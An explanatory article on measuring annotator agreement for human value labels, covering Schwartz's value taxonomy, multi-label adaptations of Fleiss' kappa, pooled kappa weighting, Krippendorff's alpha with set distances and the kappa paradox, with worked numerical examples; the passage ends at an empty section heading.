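# Annotator agreement on human value labels: how it is measured, how it changes with the breadth of the categories, and what low agreement means

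## What do annotators label when they label human values?

Annotators who label human values read a text and record which values it expresses. Psychologists, political scientists and natural language processing researchers apply this method to news articles, party manifestos, social media posts, short arguments and, more recently, chatbot replies. The annotators are experts in some projects and paid crowd workers in others. Two annotators often record different values for the same text, so researchers usually publish a measure of agreement with their labels. That measure is hard to interpret without knowing what question the annotators answered and which values they could choose from.

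A human value is a broad goal or way of acting that people hold desirable across situations, such as security or honesty. In an influential 1973 definition, the psychologist Milton Rokeach called a value an enduring belief that one way of acting, or one "end-state of existence", is preferable to its opposite. *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values* (Cheng and Fleischmann, 2010) compares seven definitions and shows that scholars differ over whether to call a value a belief, a conception or a principle, but broadly agree that it is a guide to what people consider important in life. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz added that people rank their values and use them to judge actions, people and events. By his criteria, security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Values also differ from norms and attitudes, which usually concern a particular action,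 object or situation (Schwartz, 2022).

A single short argument can rest on several values. In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who thinks South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown was too strict because its economic effects were huge and fell hardest on the most vulnerable. They label this argument "have a comfortable life", "have a stable society" and "have equality". The speaker names none of these values, so a reader has to infer them by asking why the speaker thinks the economic damage was bad. A second reader might stop at two values or add justice.

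### Expressing, holding and applying a value

The label "equality" on the lockdown argument could mean that the text expresses equality, that some person values equality, or that equality should decide whether the lockdown was right. Most annotation projects ask annotators only whether the text expresses a value.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) define value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a given value. They collected ratings from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts from X. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw a strong expression of concern for equality, and nobody saw tradition in it, but they split over humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from another person's appearance, while others barely saw that in it. Their disagreement was about how to read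 the post, and none of them had to say whether they prize humility themselves.

Psychologists use questionnaires to find out which values a person holds. The 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, for instance, describes a series of people and asks respondents how similar each one is to them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) checked that people can identify a value in a text whether or not they hold it. They had language models write replies to everyday dilemmas, each arguing from one value, and asked 42 annotators to identify that value. They required annotators to identify the intended value at least 85% of the time, with a gap of no more than 5% between those who endorsed the value and those who did not. Because this requirement was a filter for study materials, and the replies were written to make one value plain, it shows only that people can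 recognise a value they do not share when the text is clear. Annotators' own values may still affect how they read less clear texts.

Annotators also can't tell for certain from a text which values its author holds. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026), the code "not expressed" means only that the comment contains no evidence about the value. The author may still hold the value, since many topics give a speaker no reason to mention a value that matters to them.

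Applying a value goes a step beyond identifying it. Kiesel and colleagues give the example of an argument that social media is good for us because, although it may make people less polite, it makes our lives much easier. Readers can agree completely that the argument favours comfort over politeness, but to accept it they must also rank comfort higher. In formal theories of argument such as Trevor Bench-Capon's, an argument's strength depends on how its audience ranks the values behind it. *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* (2022) gives a model a text and an explicitly stated value, and the model may have to judge the same text differently when the value changes.

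A person's ranking of values doesn't determine their decisions. A parent who puts family first might turn down a promotion to be at home with the children, or accept it because the money will support them. Park and colleagues let 121 participants choose among advisors on such dilemmas. Participants most often chose the advisor that argued from their preferred value but recommended against the decision that value was meant to favour (40% of selections). So annotators could agree perfectly on which texts express equality and still differ on whether they care about equality and what should follow from it.

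AI developers collect value labels because they want systems to act in line with what people value, which more common kinds of training data record poorly. A person's preference between two answers, for example, shows which one they liked but not why. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues argue in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that designers need to know which values are at stake before an artificial agent can learn people's priorities and adjust its actions to them. Developers can then use labelled texts to train classifiers that find those values at scale, and Epstein and colleagues suggest using such classifiers to rank social media feeds. Other projects collect labels closer to application. Annotators following the guidelines in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) judge whether a question and its answer are appropriate in terms of values. Both these labels and labels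 of the values a text expresses can be called "value annotation", and a developer who confuses them will also misread the agreement figure.

### The Schwartz circle and other lists

Annotators normally work from a value taxonomy, a fixed list of values that often has levels running from specific to broad. Many recent projects take theirs from Schwartz, whose original 1992 theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motives and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Defying authority, for example, serves self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity.

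Schwartz's circle of values is a continuum, which he and his co-workers have compared to the circle of colours, and in 1992 he called his own division of it arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it more finely, into 19 values, and splits security, for instance, into personal and societal security. One reason for this split came from earlier surveys in Italy, Spain and Germany. Concern for societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has negative consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict it, and a single security score would have hidden this difference.

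Researchers can also divide the circle into broader categories. Four higher-order groups form two opposed pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. An even broader division splits the circle into halves, either growth against self-protection or a personal against a social focus. Kiesel and colleagues place the lockdown argument's three values in these categories as follows.

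| Cut of the circle | Comfortable life | Stable society | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 refined values | Security: personal | Security: societal | Universalism: concern |
| 10 basic values | Security | Security | Universalism |
| 4 higher-order groups | Conservation | Conservation | Self-transcendence |
| 2 halves, by motive | Self-protection | Self-protection | Growth |
| 2 halves, by focus | Personal | Social | Social |

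The 2012 study tested the 19 values on 6,059 people in ten countries, and its statistical analyses supported treating them as distinct. This is good evidence about how people's values are structured, but it doesn't establish that a reader can tell 19 values apart in a newspaper article. The boundaries are fuzzy even in the theory. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement, humility is on the border between conservation and self-transcendence, and face (keeping up one's public image) is between power and security.

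There are many other lists of values. Rokeach's has 36. Half are "terminal" values, or goals such as freedom and a world at peace, and half are "instrumental" values, or ways of acting such as being honest and polite. Cheng and Fleischmann compared 12 inventories, including Rokeach's and Schwartz's, grouped similar items into 48 concepts, and kept the 16 that occurred in at least five inventories. They had annotation in mind, and merged achievement and success into "accomplishment" because the two are easy to confuse when they are in the same list.

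Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, has five categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It covers moral intuitions, which people typically feel when they perceive a violation, so it leaves out goals such as power that matter in politics but aren't especially moral. Partly for this reason, *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann et al., 2026) uses Schwartz's theory for its corpus of news and manifestos.

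Some researchers write a new list of values for each subject. Liscio and colleagues had small groups of annotators derive values from citizens' opinions on COVID-19 measures and on energy policy. The COVID-19 values included mental health and economic prosperity. The researchers suspect that, in decisions about green energy, people would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and that policymakers would learn more from that choice.

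### Three meanings of "abstract"

Researchers often describe value lists as more or less abstract, but the word has several meanings. Kiesel and colleagues call the five moral foundations "rather abstract", while Scharfbillig and colleagues treat appeals to harm, injustice or betrayal, which are central to the foundations, as concrete instances of broader values. Both descriptions are defensible, because "abstract" can refer to the breadth of a category, the number of categories in the list, or the distance between a value and the wording of the text.

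A category's breadth is the range of ideas it covers, and it can vary within one list. Among Schwartz's ten values, hedonism has a single component, pleasure, while universalism covers tolerance, social justice and the protection of nature. When Schwartz chose varied questionnaire items to cover a broad value, people answered those items less consistently. Tradition, whose items also covered humility, had the lowest consistency of the ten. This finding concerns consistency within one person's answers, so it does not necessarily apply to agreement between two annotators.

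Inventories with the same number of categories can differ in how broad those categories are. The Comparative Emphasis Scale, one of the inventories that Cheng and Fleischmann reviewed, has four work values: achievement, helping, honesty and fairness. Schwartz's four higher-order groups divide up his entire circle of values, and each is far broader than honesty.

How far annotators go beyond a text's wording depends on the text and the instructions as much as on the list of values. In a forum post about a demonstration against COVID-19 measures, Liscio and colleagues found freedom mentioned outright and health only implied, although neither value is obviously broader. Guidelines can also encourage or discourage inference. Scharfbillig and colleagues told annotators to put the most directly stated meaning ahead of implied ones. Kiesel and colleagues encouraged inference by asking annotators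 to imagine the speaker being asked "Why is that good?" and to decide whether a given value might be the answer.

From here on, "abstraction level" means only how broad a taxonomy's categories are. The number of categories and their distance from the wording can change along with breadth. Going from 19 Schwartz values to 10 changes both breadth and number, and replacing Schwartz's list with one written for energy policy may also change the distance from the wording.

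### Several labels per text, and why raw agreement misleads

In multi-label annotation, an annotator may give a text no label, one or several, usually by answering a yes/no question for each value. Kiesel and colleagues put 54 such questions to three annotators for each of 5,270 arguments, about 850,000 judgments in all, and told them that one to five values per argument was typical. To save effort, Epstein and colleagues asked about the broad groups first, then asked about narrower values only where a rater had marked the parent group as present.

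Some projects record more than whether a value is present. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) scores a text's stance towards each value separately from the value's presence. Scharfbillig and colleagues mark whether a passage presents a value as attained or constrained, since one politician may praise a policy for securing freedom and another may attack it for endangering public safety. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) ties each value to a particular actor in the story and gives it a direction. Annotators can disagree on each of these added judgments, so researchers need to state which ones an agreement figure covers.

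The alternative to multi-label annotation is to have annotators choose a single value. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two of twelve annotators labelled each of 1,000 short Russian texts with the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values. The two chose the same value 62.4% of the time. When they differed, both may well have seen both values and disagreed only about which was more prominent. A single-choice design counts this as disagreement, even though the two could have agreed in a multi-label design by marking both values.

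Agreement of either kind is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that annotators reproduce each other's labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture what they are meant to capture. If annotators were told to mark "security" whenever the word "safe" appears, their agreement would be close to perfect, but the labels would exclude most of what Schwartz means by security and include phrases like "a safe bet". Scharfbillig and colleagues recruited researchers who study values even though, as they note, experts typically agree with each other only modestly more than lay annotators do. They wanted labels that stayed close to the theory, which improves validity in a way that agreement figures can't measure.

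Observed agreement, the percentage of annotator pairs that made the same decision, is a poor guide even to reliability, because nearly all decisions about a rare value are "no". In the American part of the data from Kiesel and colleagues, 0.2% of arguments carry the label "be neat and tidy" and 22.8% carry "have a stable society". Two annotators who, without reading anything, said yes at random at those rates would agree on a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of the texts, where *p* is the rate of yes answers (the prevalence of the label). That is 99.6% for "be neat and tidy" and 64.8% for "have a stable society".

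Chance-corrected coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa, which works for two or more annotators, account for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* reports a kappa of 0.582 for annotators choosing among ten values, which implies a chance agreement of only about 10%. Their raw agreement of 62.4% is slightly lower than the 64.8% of the two imaginary annotators who labeled for stable societies without reading, but the expected kappa of those two is zero.

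## How is Fleiss' kappa computed when an annotator may choose several values?

The original Fleiss' kappa requires each annotator to choose exactly one category per text, so researchers have to adapt it when annotators may choose several values. They usually treat each value as a separate yes/no question and compute a kappa for each one, and they sometimes combine the results into a single figure. An example with four invented texts shows the arithmetic.

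### One value per text

Fleiss extended kappa from a fixed pair of annotators to larger groups in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). Every text must have the same number of annotators, but different people can label different texts, which suits projects that hire crowd workers.

Suppose three annotators read four texts, and each picks the most prominent of three values in each text. The table shows how many annotators chose each value.

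| One choice each | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Equality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Observed agreement, *Po*, is the share of annotator pairs that agree on a text, averaged over all texts. Three annotators form three pairs. On text 2, only the two annotators who chose security agree, so agreement is 1/3. On the other three texts, all three pairs agree. The average over the four texts is 10/12, or 0.833. In general, if *x* out of *J* annotators choose a value, then *x*(*x* − 1)/2 of the *J*(*J* − 1)/2 pairs agree on it.

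For chance agreement, *Pe*, Fleiss imagined annotators who choose without regard to the text but at the rates found in the data. Of the 12 choices in the table, 5 are security, 4 freedom and 3 equality. Two such annotators would both choose security with probability (5/12)², and adding the same term for the other two values gives 50/144, or 0.347. Kappa is then the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

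κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*) = (0.833 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347) = 0.745

Fleiss pooled the choices of all annotators to get these rates, whereas Cohen's kappa, the older coefficient for two annotators, keeps each annotator's rates separate. Pooling hides the difference between an annotator who finds security in every text and one who finds it in almost none. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) describes Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's, as many researchers do, but also notes that it is equivalent to another coefficient, Scott's pi, when every text has the same number of annotations.

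The annotators may now choose as many values as they like. They keep their first choices, but one adds equality on text 1 and one adds freedom on text 4.

| Several choices allowed | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Fleiss' derivation assumes that the counts for each text add up to the number of annotators, but texts 1 and 4 have four marks from three annotators. The shares in the chance term (5/12, 5/12 and 4/12) therefore add up to more than one, so they can't be the probabilities of competing choices. The observed term is also wrong. Text 1 gets perfect agreement because all three pairs of annotators share security, although one annotator also marked equality. If all three had marked both security and freedom on some text, its agreement would be 200%. These problems may not cause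 an error message. The single-choice formula gives a plausible-looking but meaningless "kappa" of 0.692 for the second table.

### A yes/no question for each value

The solution is to ask, for each value separately, whether each annotator chose it. Each annotator then gives one answer per question, yes or no, as Fleiss' kappa requires. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) derive the formulas in this form in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*. They developed them to check whether teachers who grade the same mathematics exam tick the same feedback items.

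Two annotators now agree on a value if both chose it or both left it out. For security, all three pairs agree on text 1, where everyone chose it, and on texts 3 and 4, where nobody did. On text 2, two annotators chose it and one did not, so only one of the three pairs agrees. That makes 10 agreeing pairs out of 12.

The prevalence of security, *p*, is 5/12, because 5 of the 12 answers are "yes". Chance agreement at that prevalence is

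*Pe* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 25/144 + 49/144 = 74/144 = 0.514

and the label-wise kappa for security is (0.833 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.657. The same steps for the other two values give the following.

| Value | Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Label-wise kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5/12 | 10/12 = 0.833 | 74/144 = 0.514 | 46/70 = 0.657 |
| Freedom | 5/12 | 8/12 = 0.667 | 74/144 = 0.514 | 22/70 = 0.314 |
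| Equality | 4/12 | 10/12 = 0.833 | 80/144 = 0.556 | 40/64 = 0.625 |

Freedom is as common as security, but on each of two texts only one annotator marked it, and its kappa is less than half that of security. Equality has the same observed agreement as security but a slightly lower kappa, because it is a little rarer and annotators would therefore agree on it slightly more often by chance.

Some projects stop at this point and publish one kappa per label. *MAVEN* (2026), a dataset of images and text scored on societal values such as peace and justice, has eight annotators for 600 items and reports kappas between 0.757 and 0.878 for its separate value dimensions. The scores run from −2 to 2, so these kappas cover five categories rather than yes and no, but the reasons for separating the values are the same. A single figure for the whole dataset would not show that democracy, which has the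 highest rate of exact agreement in the published table (0.955), has a lower kappa (0.850) than development, whose exact agreement is only 0.886.

The same method works for any set of repeated yes-or-no judgments. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) applies it to 11 labels for distorted patterns of thinking, using repeated runs of a language model in place of annotators. Kappa then measures how consistent the model is across runs, not whether several people would read a text alike.

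### One figure for the whole list

A summary figure is useful when there are many values, such as the 54 in the argument dataset of Kiesel and colleagues. The obvious choice is the unweighted mean of the label-wise kappas, which is 0.532 in the example.

The plain mean is undefined if the list contains a value that nobody chose. If the example also included tradition and no annotator marked it on any text, observed and chance agreement on tradition would both be 1, so its kappa would be 0/0. The researcher could leave tradition out of the mean or assign its kappa a number, but the choice would affect the result. Moons and Vandervieren reanalysed a real dataset with this problem, in which three or four psychiatrists diagnosed each of 27 child psychiatric cases from a list of 20 categories, and four categories went unused.

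Their solution is to add up the numerators and the denominators over all values first and to divide only once. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, the journal version of their work, give the pooled kappa as

κ = Σ *w*(*Po* − *Pe*) / Σ *w*(1 − *Pe*)

where the sums run over the values and *w* is the importance that the researcher gives to each. With every *w* equal to 1, the example gives (46 + 22 + 40) / (70 + 70 + 64) = 108/204 = 0.529. A developer who cares twice as much about equality could set its *w* to 2, and the figure would rise to 0.552.

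Nobody chose Tradition, so it now adds zero to both the numerator and the denominator, and the pooled kappa stays at 108/204. But raw agreement, averaged over the values, rises from 0.778 to 0.833 merely because the list is longer. Menzner and Leidner (2026) show the same effect in *Multi-Label Agreement*, where three annotators marked types of bias in four news sentences. The list had 31 types, 20 of which nobody used. Deleting those 20 lowers raw agreement from 0.914 to 0.758 and leaves the pooled kappa at 0.232.

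If each annotator chooses exactly one value, the pooled kappa with equal weights reduces to ordinary Fleiss' kappa, as Moons and Vandervieren prove algebraically. When one annotator chooses security and another chooses freedom, they disagree on two yes/no questions, one for each value. The pooled sums therefore count every disagreement twice, both those observed and those the chance model predicts, and the factor of two cancels. For the single-choice table, the pooled fraction is 140/188 and the fraction in Fleiss' formula is 70/94, both equal to 0.745.

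With the same annotators and the same first choices, kappa is 0.745 when they may choose one value and 0.529 when they may choose several. It fell in this example because the annotators added values that nobody else had added. Allowing several choices can also raise kappa. If all three annotators had marked both security and freedom on text 2, where they had been split, the pooled kappa would have been 0.767.

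### How much each value counts

The pooled kappa of 0.529 and the plain mean of 0.532 are nearly equal here only because the three values are about equally common. Menzner and Leidner show what the pooled figure averages. By the definition of a label-wise kappa, *Po* − *Pe* for a value equals its kappa times (1 − *Pe*). Substituting this into the unweighted pooled formula turns it into an average of the label-wise kappas in which each has the weight 1 − *Pe*. Since *Pe* is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², that weight is

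1 − *Pe* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is the chance that two annotators who answer at random at rate *p* will disagree. The weight is largest for a value that annotators choose half the time, and it shrinks towards zero for values that they choose almost never or almost always. In the example the weights are in the proportion 70 : 70 : 64.

Moons and Vandervieren state in a footnote to the 2023 version that their statistic is "not a weighted average" of the label-wise kappas. Menzner and Leidner state that it is one. Both are right, because they mean different weights. The pooled kappa is not the average one would get by weighting each kappa with the researcher's *w* alone. It is the average with weights *w* × 2*p*(1 − *p*), of which the researcher chooses the first part and the data determine the rest. A researcher who sets every *w* to 1 to treat all values equally has therefore not done so.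 (Setting *w* to 1/(1 − *Pe*) for each value would give back the plain mean, undefined cases aside.)

If annotators chose "be neat and tidy" and "have a stable society" at the rates found in the American arguments of Kiesel and colleagues, stability would have about 88 times as much weight in the pooled kappa as tidiness. Even if annotators disagreed about tidiness every time it came up, the pooled kappa would barely change.

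A good argument for giving rare values less weight is that their label-wise kappas depend on very few decisions. Suppose one annotator marks tradition on text 1 and nobody else ever does. The kappa for tradition is then −0.091, and that single mark lowers the plain mean from 0.532 to 0.376 but the pooled kappa only to 0.469. There is a similar gap in the larger psychiatric data set, where the pooled kappa is 0.375 and the plain mean of the 16 kappas that are defined is 0.269. Two of the lowest, at −0.264 each, belong to categories that one psychiatrist used once, and each has less than 1% of the pooled weight. The four most common diagnoses have over half of it.

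Moons and Vandervieren also cite a 2008 simulation by De Vries and colleagues of Cohen's kappa for two annotators, in which pooling almost always came closer to the "true" kappa than averaging did. Moons and Vandervieren announced a similar simulation for their own statistic in 2023, but still described it as future work in 2025. The case for pooling with more than two annotators is therefore plausible, but it relies on an analogy with the two-annotator result.

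Whether common values should dominate the pooled figure depends on its purpose, which a simulation can't determine. It makes sense for them to dominate if a project wants to know how reproducible its labels are as a whole. But the pooled figure has almost no bearing on whether a developer can use the labels to find the few texts that express humility. Menzner and Leidner recommend publishing each label's prevalence and agreement along with any overall figure. Because common values carry more weight, readers seem to need this information to know which values the overall figure describes.

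### Missing ratings and small samples

In large projects, annotators rarely all read every text. Moons and Vandervieren handle this by replacing the fixed number of annotators with the number who judged each text. Observed agreement is then the number of agreeing pairs divided by the number of pairs that exist, and prevalence is the number of yes answers divided by the number of answers given.

Menzner and Leidner warn against counting a missing answer as a "no". The mistake is easy to make when a spreadsheet stores choices as ones and leaves everything else blank. Suppose the annotator who marked both equality and freedom on text 4 had never reached that text. The other two chose equality there, and the kappa for equality, computed from the answers that exist, is 0.496. Filling the gap with a zero adds a disagreement that never took place, and the kappa drops to 0.111.

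The correction for missing ratings works only if the ratings are missing at random. If annotators skip the texts they find hard, the remaining ratings come from easier texts and kappa will be too high. Moons and Vandervieren also advise against showing annotators only part of the list of values, because people who can't choose the value they have in mind may choose another. They have a separate version of kappa for lists in which annotators can choose a specific value only after choosing its parent.

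When texts have different numbers of annotators, even the sign of a rare value's kappa can depend on how many annotators happened to label the text where it appears. A text with four annotators has six pairs of annotators and a text with three has only three, so the first counts twice as much in observed agreement but only four-thirds as much in prevalence. In the psychiatric data, schizophrenic or paranoid disorder and psychosexual disorder were each diagnosed only once, by one psychiatrist whose colleagues disagreed. Their kappas are 0.157 and −0.264, and they differ only because three psychiatrists saw the first case and four saw the second. If every case had had the same number of psychiatrists, both kappas would have been about −0.01.

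Every kappa is unstable in small samples, even for common values. Removing text 3 from the example would lower the pooled kappa from 0.529 to 0.333. Moons and Vandervieren have no formula yet for the sampling error of their statistic, so they estimate it by bootstrapping. They recompute kappa on 10,000 samples, each made by drawing texts at random from the original sample, with replacement, and keeping all the answers each text received. For one exam question, with three teachers and six students, a weighted form of the pooled kappa was 0.692. About 89% of the bootstrap samples gave a kappa of 0.61 or more, but almost 4% gave a negative one.

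### When two annotators both leave a value out

All of these formulas count two annotators who both leave a value out as agreeing as much as two who both choose it. Moons and Vandervieren call this a "philosophical premise" of their statistic and ask users to consider whether it suits their case. It affects the result when annotators may choose several values, but not when they choose only one, because the joint omissions then cancel out in the reduction to Fleiss' kappa.

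Counting it as agreement when two annotators both leave a value unmarked can seem absurd at first. Suppose that each marks three of 54 values on an argument and they have none in common. They still gave the same yes-or-no answer for 48 of the 54 values, an agreement of 89%. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Viewers may disagree about which it is, but they all agree that it isn't a horse, a cow or any other animal.

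Chance correction removes most of this credit. If all 54 values were equally common and each argument had three, chance agreement would be 89.5%, and two annotators who followed this pattern throughout would have a kappa slightly below zero. Chance correction is also why the pooled kappa did not change when tradition was added to the list.

Irrelevant texts, however, can raise the pooled kappa. Adding four weather reports in which all three annotators find no value raises it from 0.529 to 0.644, even though agreement on the original four texts is unchanged. With more and more weather reports, it would approach 0.714. Whether this increase is informative depends on the purpose of the labels. A classifier that ranks a social media feed has to recognise the many posts that express no value, so it is useful to know that annotators can do so reliably. For a researcher who wants to know whether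 people read the same values into political speeches, the weather reports only make agreement look better than it is. Two projects with equally careful annotators could report different kappas just because one had more texts without any values, so it helps to know what share of the texts these were.

Menzner and Leidner contrast the rabbit and duck with an aircraft inspection, where engineers go through a checklist of possible defects and leave nearly every box blank. Each blank records that they checked for a defect and didn't find it. Menzner and Leidner suggest judging joint omissions by whether annotators considered every label, and by whether confirming that a label is absent matters about as much as confirming that it is present. Whether annotators considered every label depends partly on the design of the task. An annotator who answers a separate question about each value has at least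 had to consider it, but one who scans a long list and ticks what stands out may leave humility blank without thinking of it. Two people who overlook the same value will then count as agreeing.

A value that every annotator chooses for every text also drops out of the pooled kappa. Moons and Vandervieren give an example with four annotators, ten texts and three categories. All four annotators apply two of the categories to every text, and they split two against two on the third. The pooled kappa is −0.333, the lowest possible with four annotators. Moons and Vandervieren suggest setting chance agreement to zero for categories that everybody always chooses, which raises the pooled kappa to 0.733. They allow the same correction for unused categories where the research context calls for it, but that would bring back the problem that pooling had solved. Applied to the unused tradition label in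 the four-text example, it would raise the pooled kappa from 0.529 to 0.724.

Ignoring joint omissions altogether also causes problems. In the exam data, two of the three teachers ticked nothing for one student. A measure of overlap divides the number of items both teachers ticked by the number either ticked. For these two, the result is again 0/0, even though they agreed completely. The set distances used with Krippendorff's alpha handle this case in different ways.

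Pooled kappa also ignores how similar two values are, because it treats each value as a separate yes-or-no decision. If one annotator marks "security: personal" and another marks "security: societal", this counts as two disagreements, the same number as if the second annotator had marked hedonism. Menzner and Leidner advise against the simple pooled form when labels depend on one another, as neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle do.

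## Which other coefficients are used, and when do they disagree?

Krippendorff's alpha lets researchers decide how far apart two annotations are, so "security: personal" and "security: societal" need not count as a complete mismatch. Other coefficients keep the yes/no comparison of the pooled kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. These estimates are similar for values that annotators mark about half the time, but for rare values they can differ so much that the same labels score 0.2 on one coefficient and 0.9 on another.

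### Krippendorff's alpha

The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff based alpha on disagreement:

α = 1 − *Do* / *De*

Observed disagreement, *Do*, is the average distance between two annotators' labels for the same text. Expected disagreement, *De*, is the average distance between any two labels in the data, whichever texts they belong to. Alpha is one if annotators always give a text identical labels, and zero if their labels for the same text are no closer on average than labels picked at random. The formula works for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, but the researcher has to choose how to measure distance.

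The simplest distance for multi-label data is Hamming distance, the share of values on which two annotators gave different yes/no answers. Menzner and Leidner show that Krippendorff's alpha with this distance is almost identical to the pooled kappa, because observed disagreement is one minus observed agreement and expected disagreement is very nearly one minus chance agreement. The two coefficients differ slightly because alpha's chance model pairs each annotation only with the others, while kappa's also pairs it with itself. With *M* annotations (texts times annotators), alpha exceeds kappa by (1 − κ)/*M*.

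In the example with four texts and three annotators, *M* is 12, so a pooled kappa of 0.529 becomes an alpha of 0.569. With 1,000 texts, the difference would be less than 0.0002. Hamming alpha and the pooled kappa are therefore interchangeable in a dataset of normal size.

For two annotators, alpha approaches Scott's pi in large samples because both pool the annotators' rates of using each label. Cohen's kappa keeps those rates separate, so James is not quite right to describe alpha for two annotators as mathematically equivalent to it.

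### Distances between sets of values

Suppose one reader of the lockdown argument marks comfortable life, stable society and equality, and another marks only stable society and equality. They differ on one of the 54 values, so their Hamming distance is only 0.02.

Jaccard distance leaves out the values that neither reader marked. It is the number of values that only one reader marked, divided by the number that at least one marked. The two readers marked three values between them, and both marked two of those, so their Jaccard distance is 1/3.

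Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Here one set contains the other, so the Jaccard overlap of 2/3 is multiplied by 2/3 to give 4/9, and the MASI distance is 5/9. The table also shows the result if the second reader adds justice.

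| Second reader's values | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable society, equality | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Stable society, equality, justice | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

MASI suits projects where it makes sense to count a disagreement as milder when one annotator's labels are a subset of another's. An annotator who marks only two of the values another marked may just have inferred less from the argument, while one who marks justice instead of comfort has read it differently.

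Researchers put these distances into alpha to get chance-corrected coefficients. In the four-text example, alpha is 0.569 with Hamming distance, 0.529 with Jaccard and 0.475 with MASI. Moons and Vandervieren describe an older coefficient, published by Mezzich and colleagues in 1981, that puts the average Jaccard overlap into the kappa formula. It calculates chance agreement from all pairs of annotations in the data, so with complete data it is algebraically the same as Jaccard alpha.

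When two annotators both mark nothing, their Jaccard overlap is 0/0, so the researcher has to choose a distance. Zero is the natural choice, because the annotators agree. But with that choice, adding four weather reports in which nobody finds any value raises Jaccard alpha from 0.529 to 0.759, while the pooled kappa rises only to 0.644. An empty set is at the maximum Jaccard distance from every non-empty set, so texts without values greatly increase the expected disagreement. Joint omissions can therefore affect Jaccard alpha more than pooled kappa, even if the researcher chose Jaccard to exclude them.

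Neither Jaccard nor MASI accounts for similarity between values. If one annotator marks only personal security and another marks only societal security, both measures give the maximum distance of 1. For related labels, Menzner and Leidner recommend a distance designed for the task. A researcher could, for instance, count confusion between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle as half a disagreement. This seems sensible, but the weight of one half is a judgment, and alphas from studies that use different weights are not comparable.

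### High agreement with a kappa near zero

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. In one evaluation, three annotators looked at 698 of these items, from 100 situations, and judged whether each was relevant. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90.3% of judgments, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073.

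The two figures imply how much agreement the chance model expected. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives

*Pe* = (*Po* − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.903 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) = 0.895

If the judgment was a yes/no question and *p* is the share of one answer, *p*² + (1 − *p*)² must equal 0.895, so about 94% of the answers were the same. That answer was presumably "relevant", since GPT-4 had produced the items as relevant ones. Two annotators answering at random at those rates would have agreed 89.5% of the time, and the real annotators agreed less than one percentage point more often.

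A larger quality check of the dataset showed the same pattern. Annotators rated 97% of items "good", with a kappa of 0.04. Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the skewed data and point out that all three annotators approved 91% of the items. But three annotators who each chose "good" at random 97% of the time would also all approve 91% of the items (0.97³). The ratings are evidence that annotators approve of nearly everything in the dataset, which is what the researchers mainly wanted to know, but not that a second group of annotators would reject the same items.

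Statisticians call high observed agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and they disagree about whether it is a fault. According to Moons and Vandervieren, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if annotators had made every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects are very alike. On their view, kappa is low for the relevance judgments because nearly all the items were relevant and annotators could hardly tell which ones were not.

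### AC1 and the fixed baseline

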